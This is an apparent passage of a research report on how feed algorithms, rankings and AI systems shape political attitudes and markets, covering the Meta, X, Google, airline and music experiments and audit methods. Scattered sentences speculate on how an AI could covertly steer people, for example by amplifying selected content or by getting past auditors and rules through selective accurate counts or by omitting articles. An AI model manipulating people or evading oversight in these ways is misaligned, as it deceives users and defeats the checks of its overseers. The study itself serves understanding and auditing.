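Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments. In the best known, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the participants had answered invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020 and agreed to complete surveys and share data on their online activity.

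People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change over three months in people's positions on issues, political knowledge or *affective polarization*, which is how much more coldly people feel towards the opposing party than towards their own.

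Another experiment in the project removed political adverts from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential adverts targeted the party's supporters, and many asked for money, so removing them may have done little to reduce users' exposure to persuasion.

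These results are evidence against feeds easily changing political attitudes within a few months, but weaker evidence about their effects over many years. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham notes that in three of Meta's experiments, changing Facebook's algorithm had an estimated effect on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while national polarization has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. He concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media caused much of this growth, though he has other reasons to doubt that it did.

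A simple calculation supports him. Suppose Facebook's algorithm had caused all of that growth, at a steady rate over ten years, and that switching it off reversed the growth at the same rate. Three months without the algorithm would then reduce polarization by 1.1/40, or about 0.028 standard deviations, which is within the limit even under this extreme theory.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

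Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiment. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false stories about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news articles. From 3 November 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%, and the drop lasted until March. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the drop overlapped more than half of it.

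This mainly affects the finding by Guess and colleagues that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which made the algorithm seem to protect against misinformation. If the 24% drop had applied throughout the experiment and only to the algorithmic feed, the feed under Facebook's usual algorithm would have contained about 22% less than the chronological one. The true value could lie between these figures, but the calculation is rough because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the timing doesn't match exactly and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

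The dispute matters less for the finding about attitudes, because nobody has shown that attitudes would have changed under the usual algorithm. But for much of its duration, the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. Guess and colleagues accepted that a different algorithm might have given different results.

Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers often register their plans before an experiment, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed. The emergency changes also demonstrated Meta's power. Within weeks, the company apparently reduced the share of views going to untrustworthy news for a very large number of users. Many people would welcome the purpose, but outsiders still don't know when most of the changes took effect.

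### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

The Meta experiment could measure only the effect of leaving an algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects both of switching to an algorithmic feed and of leaving one, on X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

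People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with more conservative views on several current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on these views among people who started on it.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | 95% interval | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
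| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |

The intervals are wide because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. An index that combines all the questions about policy and current events gives stronger evidence, moving 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (P = 0.004) when people switched the algorithm on. Switching it off had no effect, and this isn't due to a small sample, because about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

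Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The study doesn't establish that the algorithm changed any votes.

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect posts from both feeds and find out what the algorithm was promoting. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes, so some of the political tilt might be a by-product of promoting popular posts. The study doesn't show whether anyone at X intended the tilt.

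The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among participants who switched it on, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers calculated that if those who had switched it on returned to a chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off didn't lead a noticeable number of people to unfollow accounts.

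Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. By then, it had led people to accounts they liked, and those accounts stayed in their feeds. In the opinion models described earlier, by contrast, a shift fades once the AI stops editing, partly because the models assume that people's ties don't change. An AI that changes whom people listen to could have a lasting effect, which ordering it to stop might not undo.

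Another possible explanation is that users of the two feeds already differed before the experiment. The researchers assigned the new feed at random, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, some people may like to be in control more than others, and those who dislike algorithms may react differently to an algorithmic feed.

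The researchers also relied mostly on participants to report whether they had used their assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time, and checks on a smaller group gave a similar figure. Some participants therefore didn't get their assigned feed, which probably made the measured effects slightly smaller.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as the pages loaded.

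The extension used a language model to look for eight features in each political post, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and biased judgement of facts. It counted posts with at least four of these features as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and showing other participants more of them. Each treatment had its own control group.

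Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). According to Piccardi and colleagues, changes of this size normally take about three years in the US population. But both intervals come close to zero, so the effects may be smaller than they look. They also may not have lasted, since the researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended.

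The first treatment changed only the ranking of posts. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University, and participants could still find the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. To increase hostile content, however, the researchers had to insert about 11 posts a day from other participants' feeds, because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

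In practice, few people did. The reordering cut the number of hostile posts participants saw by 91%, almost as much as deleting them would have. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that order matters mainly because it determines what people read, since a post ranked low enough in an endless feed is practically unavailable.

Afterwards, 74% of the participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. The participants didn't post, share or use X significantly more or less than the control groups. A platform that made this change for everyone would probably receive few complaints and lose little business.

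This experiment suggests that ranking can change a collective attitude in a chosen direction. Many people would approve of the direction the first group moved in, but whoever controlled the extension could have chosen the other direction. The experiment doesn't demonstrate control over an election, because warmer feelings between parties don't favour a candidate.

### How far the studies conflict

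The results look inconsistent at first, but they overlap less than it seems.

| Study | Change | Length | Views on issues | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
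| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | More conservative on current issues | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X, 2024 | 1 week | Not a main outcome | About 2 degrees warmer |

Switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes in two roughly similar experiments, one at Meta and one at X. The only experiment in the table that switched an algorithm on did find an effect, which suggests that it matters whether the algorithm is being turned on or off and how much people have been exposed to it before. Most participants in the Meta study had presumably used algorithmic feeds for years, so any lasting influence would have happened before the study began.

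Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some support for this, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarized. But a similar experiment during the 2020 election found almost no effect on polarization. Leaving may have reduced support for Trump, though this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

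Effects also depend on the outcome measured. Party loyalty and feelings about the other side develop over years, and people are well aware of them. Opinions about a new criminal investigation or a foreign president are easier to change because many people have thought less about them. Similarly, in the laboratory experiments, biased search results affected views of unfamiliar candidates several times as much as views of familiar ones.

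This can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in affective polarization within a week when the other studies found none in months. A more likely explanation is that they changed only the hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed combines changes that could offset one another. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content, which might make them feel warmer towards the other party, but also more political content, which might do the opposite. So individual parts of the feed could have real effects even if the average effect is near zero. An AI trying to steer people would look for those parts rather than use a chronological feed.

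The platforms also differ. Facebook's feed contains many posts by friends and relatives, while X is more political and has an owner with well-known political views. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a commentary quoted by Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, warn that findings about Twitter from four years earlier may not apply to X today. No published experiment has tried to find the feed that would move a population's views furthest, so these results don't set an upper limit on what a capable AI could do.

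### Effects that reach everyone at once

All of these experiments treat some individuals differently from others and compare the results. This comparison gives the full effect of a feed only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call this condition the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, and social networks violate it because their users influence one another.

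*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives the example of a person with a chronological feed who still sees what friends share, including posts the friends may have found through the algorithm. The algorithm therefore still partly influences this person. A comparison with algorithmic feeds misses this indirect influence, so a result near zero may reflect that bias rather than a weak algorithm.

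The 2010 Facebook experiment shows how much of an effect a comparison between treatment and control groups can miss. About 98% of users received the message with pictures, so people in the control group had nearly as many close friends who had seen it as everyone else. Any influence from those friends raised turnout in both groups, so the difference between the groups didn't include it. That difference corresponds to 60,000 votes. The researchers estimated the other 280,000 only by comparing people according to how many of their friends had received the message. If their estimate is right, comparing the two groups alone would have missed more than 80% of the effect.

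The same thing happens in the earlier example of an AI that edits posts, where the average opinion rises from 0.45 to 0.545. Suppose researchers protect one typical person from the AI, so she reads her friends' posts unedited. Her friends' opinions have already risen to 0.545, so hers settles at about 0.516. She differs from the others by 0.028, less than a third of the AI's true effect of 0.095.

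An experiment that compares an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can't detect effects that reach both groups equally. For example, if an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers may start to write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will read those too.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains a related distinction that economists make between partial and general equilibrium. Training one person as an electrician may raise that person's wages a lot, but training everyone wouldn't raise all wages by the same amount. Similarly, a teenager who gives up a social media app alone may lose touch with friends who still use it, but nobody would be left out if they all gave it up together. An experiment on individual teenagers could therefore find that giving up the app makes people lonelier even if everyone would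 be better off without it.

As the example of the electricians shows, the effect on a whole population can also be smaller than the effect on individuals. If one party's supporters got extra reminders to vote, the other party might notice the higher turnout and campaign harder. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* argues that on social media the bias mostly leads researchers to underestimate effects. That is a reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that feeds are harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm, because the true effect could be large or small when the measured effect is small.

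Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed, a method called *graph cluster randomization*. They might, for example, give everyone in one town a chronological feed and everyone in another an algorithmic one. Friends would then mostly see the same kind of feed, so the comparison would include their influence on one another. But people also have friends in other towns, and an experiment on 50 towns has much less statistical power than one that assigns the same million residents individually. It might miss a change of 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide a close election.

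## Evidence from markets and culture

Companies that rank products can profit from biasing the order, and some have done so. Unlike the political experiments, these are cases of a ranking's owner deliberately steering people for years, and sales figures and court files record much of what happened. Evidence about music and writing comes mostly from experiments.

### American Airlines and the first screen

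In 1976 American Airlines began offering its reservation system, SABRE, to travel agents. An agent typed in a route and a time, and the system listed flights by American and its competitors. By the mid-1980s, agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used SABRE and another 27% used United's system, Apollo, according to a US appeals court ruling, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985).

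The computer reservations systems that travel agents used could show only seven or eight flights on a screen. A 1982 study by American Airlines found that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and one from the first screen 92% of the time. This is partly because the first flight is often the best one. But the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) concludes that position alone also brings a flight more bookings, and that the airlines had long known this.

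The Seventh Circuit explained one technique with an invented example. Frontier has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. A customer wants to leave around noon, and the travel agent's reservation system belongs to United. The system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. Both real departure times are on the screen, so a reasonably alert agent isn't fooled, and many customers don't mind leaving 25 minutes later. Yet according to the court, this kind of bias apparently earned the systems' owners millions of dollars in extra fares.

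Serious complaints about SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, would have been hard to find among passengers but easy to find among airlines. In late 1981, New York Air began flying from La Guardia to Detroit in competition with American. Its flights soon appeared at the bottom of SABRE's screen, its bookings dried up, and it dropped all eight of its daily flights. SABRE also once withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where American competed. Some passengers probably paid more as a result, without learning that a cheaper fare existed.

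American Airlines' president, Bob Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the airline had built its reservation system to gain market share by displaying its own flights more prominently.

### What the 1984 rules changed

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, barred airline-owned systems from using a carrier's identity to select or rank flights. The Board had found that travel agencies and their customers could not prevent this bias or offset its effects.

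Several owners found ways around the rule. It covered only a system's main display, so some systems added biased secondary displays, which regulators later banned too. A system could also use criteria that looked neutral but favored its owner. American, for example, asked regulators to reduce the weight other systems gave to total journey time, and internal documents showed that this criterion tended to push American's flights down the list.

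When ranking flights, Apollo gave heavy weight to how close the departure was to the time the customer had asked for, so it listed some inconvenient connecting flights above flights that needed no change of plane. This helped United and US Airways, which ran many connections through their hubs, and hurt Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which did not. The formula named no airline, and passengers do care about departure time, so it would have been hard to prove that United intended the bias.

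In 1997 the Department of Transportation responded by regulating the formula itself. Every display had to either give significant weight to journey time or put single-plane flights ahead of connections. The department put off a broader proposal to require that every display be rationally related to what consumers want. Earlier in the decade it had rejected a similar idea, partly because it doubted that there was a single best way to list flights.

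The effect of the 1984 rules on the owners' revenue is uncertain. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found too little evidence to say how much extra revenue the owners were earning. *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), GAO testimony to a congressional committee, gave newer figures. The owners' analyses suggested that having a reservation system raised their airline revenue by 9% to 24% before the rules and by 9% to 15% afterwards. The Transportation Department estimated 12% to 40% for the later period.

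Removing the obvious bias seems to have eliminated only part of the owners' advantage. The department attributed the rest to a "halo effect", in which agents favoured the airline that supplied their equipment and with which they had a good relationship. Some of it may also have come from the neutral-looking criteria.

The ban on display bias expired on 31 July 2004. By then, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The department thought the main remaining danger was that the systems would sell favourable positions to airlines.

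### Google's shopping results

Google began favouring its own price-comparison service in Germany and the UK in January 2008, and later in 11 other European countries. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announces a €2.42 billion fine for this, Google put its own service at or near the top of the search results, while its ordinary ranking formulas demoted competing services. The highest-ranked competitor appeared on page four on average, and even the first result on page two gets only about 1% of clicks.

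Traffic to certain competitors suddenly fell by 85% in the UK, 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Meanwhile, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany.

The Commission had evidence that people click on the top result partly because of its position, since moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the same question without Google's help. Their browser extension, Powermeter, rearranged each search page before the user saw it, choosing the arrangement at random. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

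In the usual order, people clicked on the first result 43% of the time. When Powermeter swapped it with the second, people clicked on it only 24% of the time. The paper's summary gives the average loss as 42%. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by more than half, much as the Commission had found. Whichever result came first usually got the most clicks. But Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did there, so relevance also mattered.

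Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the largest effect when they combined two changes, moving the first result to second place and showing ads and boxes above it. On pages where Google normally shows a shopping box, this cut the result's clicks by 66% compared with having nothing above it. The loss was 53% when they counted only the effect of the boxes and the move to second place, leaving any ads where they were. Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such pages, but those are the searches that matter to a price-comparison site.

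These figures give a lower bound on Google's *performative power*, though the participants were people the researchers had contacted personally and may not be typical.

In a trial run, nobody seemed to notice Powermeter's changes. But an experiment on Bing for the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because it made the search results noticeably worse. A platform that wants to steer people without their noticing may therefore have to choose among results that are all fairly good.

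Individual shoppers had little to complain about, because Google's box led them to real products from real shops, though perhaps not at the lowest price. But the Commission argued that consumers as a whole lost genuine choice. The obvious victims were the competing services, which could see that their traffic had collapsed and complain to a regulator.

According to the Commission, some competitors recovered only part of their traffic. Google told Euronews (2024) that changes it made in 2017 had since brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that a dominant company doesn't always break the law by favouring its own service, but that Google did because of the characteristics of the market and the way it had behaved.

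The dispute continues under a newer law, the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search still ranks Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than others. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the parent company's turnover. Google's fines that day totalled €890 million, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The search decision makes no finding about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with Google's search results.

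### From clicks to purchases and prices

Not every click leads to a purchase, so the effect on sales could be smaller than these figures suggest. Raluca Ursu examined this in *The Power of Rankings* (2018), using searches for which the travel site Expedia had listed hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it.

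Position therefore affected which hotels people considered but not how they judged them. This fits the laboratory evidence that the order of search results matters mainly because it determines what people read. A high position still brings a hotel more bookings because more people look at it. Some travellers presumably missed a hotel they would have preferred, but they had no way of knowing. The data come from separate searches, so they can't show whether a hotel kept any advantage after it lost its high position.

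Attention can also move prices in financial markets. The trading app Robinhood had a "Top Movers" list, which showed the 20 stocks whose prices had risen or fallen most that day. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), Brad Barber and colleagues found that ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood's users, compared with 24% for small investors in general. The researchers attribute this greater concentration partly to the users' inexperience and partly to features of the app, including the list.

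The stocks that Robinhood's users bought most heavily on a given day returned, on average, 4.7% less over the next 20 trading days than a standard benchmark predicted. This figure includes stocks that users found without the list, so the list accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Unlike the airline passengers, these buyers were individually worse off, by an amount one can estimate. Yet the list was accurate and the same for everyone. The collective effect was short-lived, since prices seem to have risen while people were buying and fallen back afterwards. The list followed a fixed formula and did not favour any particular company, so the crowding looks more like a by-product than steering.

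### Hit songs and first votes

Listeners can't compare songs by departure time or price, so they may rely more on what others like. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website, later known as Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

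Hits were bigger in these worlds than among people who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent listeners but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by popularity than when it arranged them randomly with their counts. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

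Nobody was steering these worlds, and the download counts were accurate. If chance differences among the first few visitors can turn a middling song into a hit, an AI that chose what those visitors heard first could probably make such songs hits more often. It would have much less influence over the success of a song that nearly everybody disliked.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then tried to steer a market with another 12,207 people. They let download counts build up normally, then inverted them in some worlds, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking partly came true, because people downloaded songs more when they looked popular and less when they looked unpopular. But the best songs recovered in the long run, so the whole ranking did not stay inverted.

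People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list led them to songs they didn't like. Each listener lost very little. Bands with good songs lost more, though the best bands' losses were temporary. A person-level clause would forbid this method because the counts were false, but it probably wouldn't stop an AI from showing accurate counts only when they helped the song it preferred.

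A single vote can have a similar effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a social news site one upvote and others one downvote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Comments with the extra downvote did not end up with lower scores, because other users offset it with upvotes.

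The upvote's advantage lasted for the whole study, and it is hard to say who was worse off. Readers saw a slightly inflated score, and people who wrote competing comments may have received a little less attention. Users seem to have resisted unfair criticism better than unearned praise, so an AI might find it easier to promote something than to suppress it. The effect also varied by topic, appearing in discussions of politics and business, for example, but not economics.

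### Playlists and popularity rankings

Spotify's editors can have a large influence on what people listen to by choosing songs for playlists. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel measured this effect in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018). Spotify's most popular playlist, Today's Top Hits, had 18.5 million followers at the time. Being added to it brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000.

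Streams dropped again when Spotify took a song off the list, so much of the effect lasted only as long as the placement. New artists may have benefited for longer, because a place on a New Music Friday list made a song considerably more likely to succeed. Listeners can skip a song they don't like, but the musician who would otherwise have had the place loses a lot of money and usually can't know that it would have been theirs.

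Ranking by popularity can be biased even without an editor. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) shows mathematically that, under some conditions, one side of a debate gets more total clicks when it has fewer articles.

Suppose a site has three articles in favour of the airport and 17 against it. Of every 100 readers, 40 want to read something in favour, 40 want something against, and 20 don't mind. Each favourable article gets about 13 clicks from the first group, while each opposing article gets only two or three from the second. A ranking by popularity therefore moves the favourable articles to the top. The 20 readers who don't mind then mostly click on those, which keeps them there.

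In the model, each step up the list multiplies an article's chance of a click by a number β. If readers with a firm preference are rare enough, the side with fewer articles ends up on top whenever it has fewer than *M*/(1 + β) of the *M* articles. With 20 articles and β = 1.1, that means nine or fewer. The pattern also appeared in simulations where most readers had a preference, even when seven times as many preferred the side with more articles.

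An AI that ranks articles by popularity could therefore help one side by leaving out most of its articles. An auditor who only counted articles would conclude that the AI was biased against that side. Readers can still find something they agree with, so the people most clearly harmed are those who wrote for the side with more articles. In the model, the ranking is stable once formed, so the favored side's advantage could last.

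### AI agents that do the shopping

If an AI agent does the shopping, a platform has to influence the agent instead of the customer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues tested what influences such agents by randomly changing products' positions, prices, ratings and labels in a mock online shop. Agents built on several leading models all favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They also tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those that the platform endorsed.

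In another simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better offer. A marketplace could exploit this by delivering one company's messages slightly sooner, without changing their content.

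These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models may have weaker or different biases. But the biases could add up in a way that human habits don't, because a million copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake. Allouah and colleagues found that the agents' purchases sometimes concentrated on a few products, and that small changes to a product's description could greatly increase its market share.

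The customer is worse off if the agent buys an inferior product, though only slightly when the alternatives are similar. A seller in a column the agent favors less could lose much of its business. An update to the model could move the advantage to a different column, and sellers could do little except adapt again.

### Helping each person and narrowing the whole

AI can also change a culture without anyone trying to steer it. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, and the initially least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

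No writer in this experiment was worse off, and each had a good reason to accept the help. But readers lose variety across the whole collection, even though a typical story is better. The experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show whether people would keep writing similar stories after they stopped using the AI.

Some writers may lose more of their own style than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics connected with their own culture. Automatic suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The Indian writers could reject any suggestion, and no suggestion was deceptive. But if millions of people use the same tool, the style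 it suggests could become more common everywhere, including in the text that companies use to train later models.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, provides similar evidence from an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller and involved 22% less engagement between scientists whose work built on the same papers.

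These are correlations, and ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may be more likely to use AI. The data also go back decades, so most of the AI is older machine learning, not chatbots. One plausible explanation is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws researchers towards established problems. This shift could be hard to reverse, because each scientist who moves to a less popular topic gives up some of the personal advantage. People who would have benefited from the neglected research lose out, and they can't know which discoveries they missed.

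## Audits of deployed systems and the limits of detection

Regulators who investigated the airlines' reservation systems could read internal documents. Researchers who want to know whether a search engine, feed or AI assistant favours one side usually have much less evidence. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that saves the pages they see, or to donate records such as their browsing history. They can also create *test accounts*, automated users that record whatever the platform shows them. Platforms occasionally publish their own data. These methods all reveal much more about what people see than about how it affects them.

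### Twitter's experiment on its own feed

When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group of nearly two million daily active accounts to find out which politicians gained from the algorithm. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

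"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured *amplification*, which is how much more likely people with a personalised feed were to see a party's tweets than people with a chronological feed. A figure of 0% means equally likely, and 100% means twice as likely. The data covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. In Germany, the seventh, the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

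But when Huszár and colleagues measured each politician's amplification separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 people on chronological feeds and 20 on personalised ones, so each has an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same 10 people on chronological feeds but different people on personalised ones, their combined audience grows from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. If they reach different people on chronological feeds but the same 20 on personalised ones, their combined audience stays at 20, an amplification of 0%. An auditor who checked politicians one at a time would therefore miss a bias between parties.

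The study probably understates the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm also affected the control group indirectly. It also doesn't explain the tilt, which might come from differences in how parties use Twitter. And a chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it favours people who post often.

For US news sites, the results depended partly on which organisation rated the sites' politics. The algorithm amplified strongly right-wing sites only slightly more than strongly left-wing ones under one organisation's ratings, but clearly more under another's.

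### What Google shows and what people choose

For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues used a browser extension to save the search results that volunteers saw around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They also recorded which results the volunteers followed and which other sites they visited. Each news site had a score based on who shared it in a large group of Twitter users, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

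| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar sites, and the small differences came largely from what people searched for and from characteristics such as age. Robertson and colleagues conclude that people's own choices, more than Google's algorithm, lead them to partisan news. This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps people in a "filter bubble" of views they already hold.

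It is weaker evidence against steering. If Google showed everyone the same slanted list, the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' results would be zero, so this test would miss the airport scheme. The average score wouldn't reveal it either because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, a site that scores zero isn't necessarily neutral. The scores also apply to whole sites, so they can't detect a search engine that selects a newspaper's most favorable articles about one candidate.

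Google's ranking may also cause some of what looks like free choice in the second row of the table. According to *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), ranking matters more than familiarity when people select news.

### Audits with test accounts

Test accounts let researchers control everything about a user. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts a week in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

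In 323 usable runs, the Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and followers didn't explain the imbalance, most of which came from videos attacking the other party. The classification covered only videos with English transcripts, which were less than a quarter of the total. Accounts that watch ten videos and then pause for an hour also may not get the same recommendations as people.

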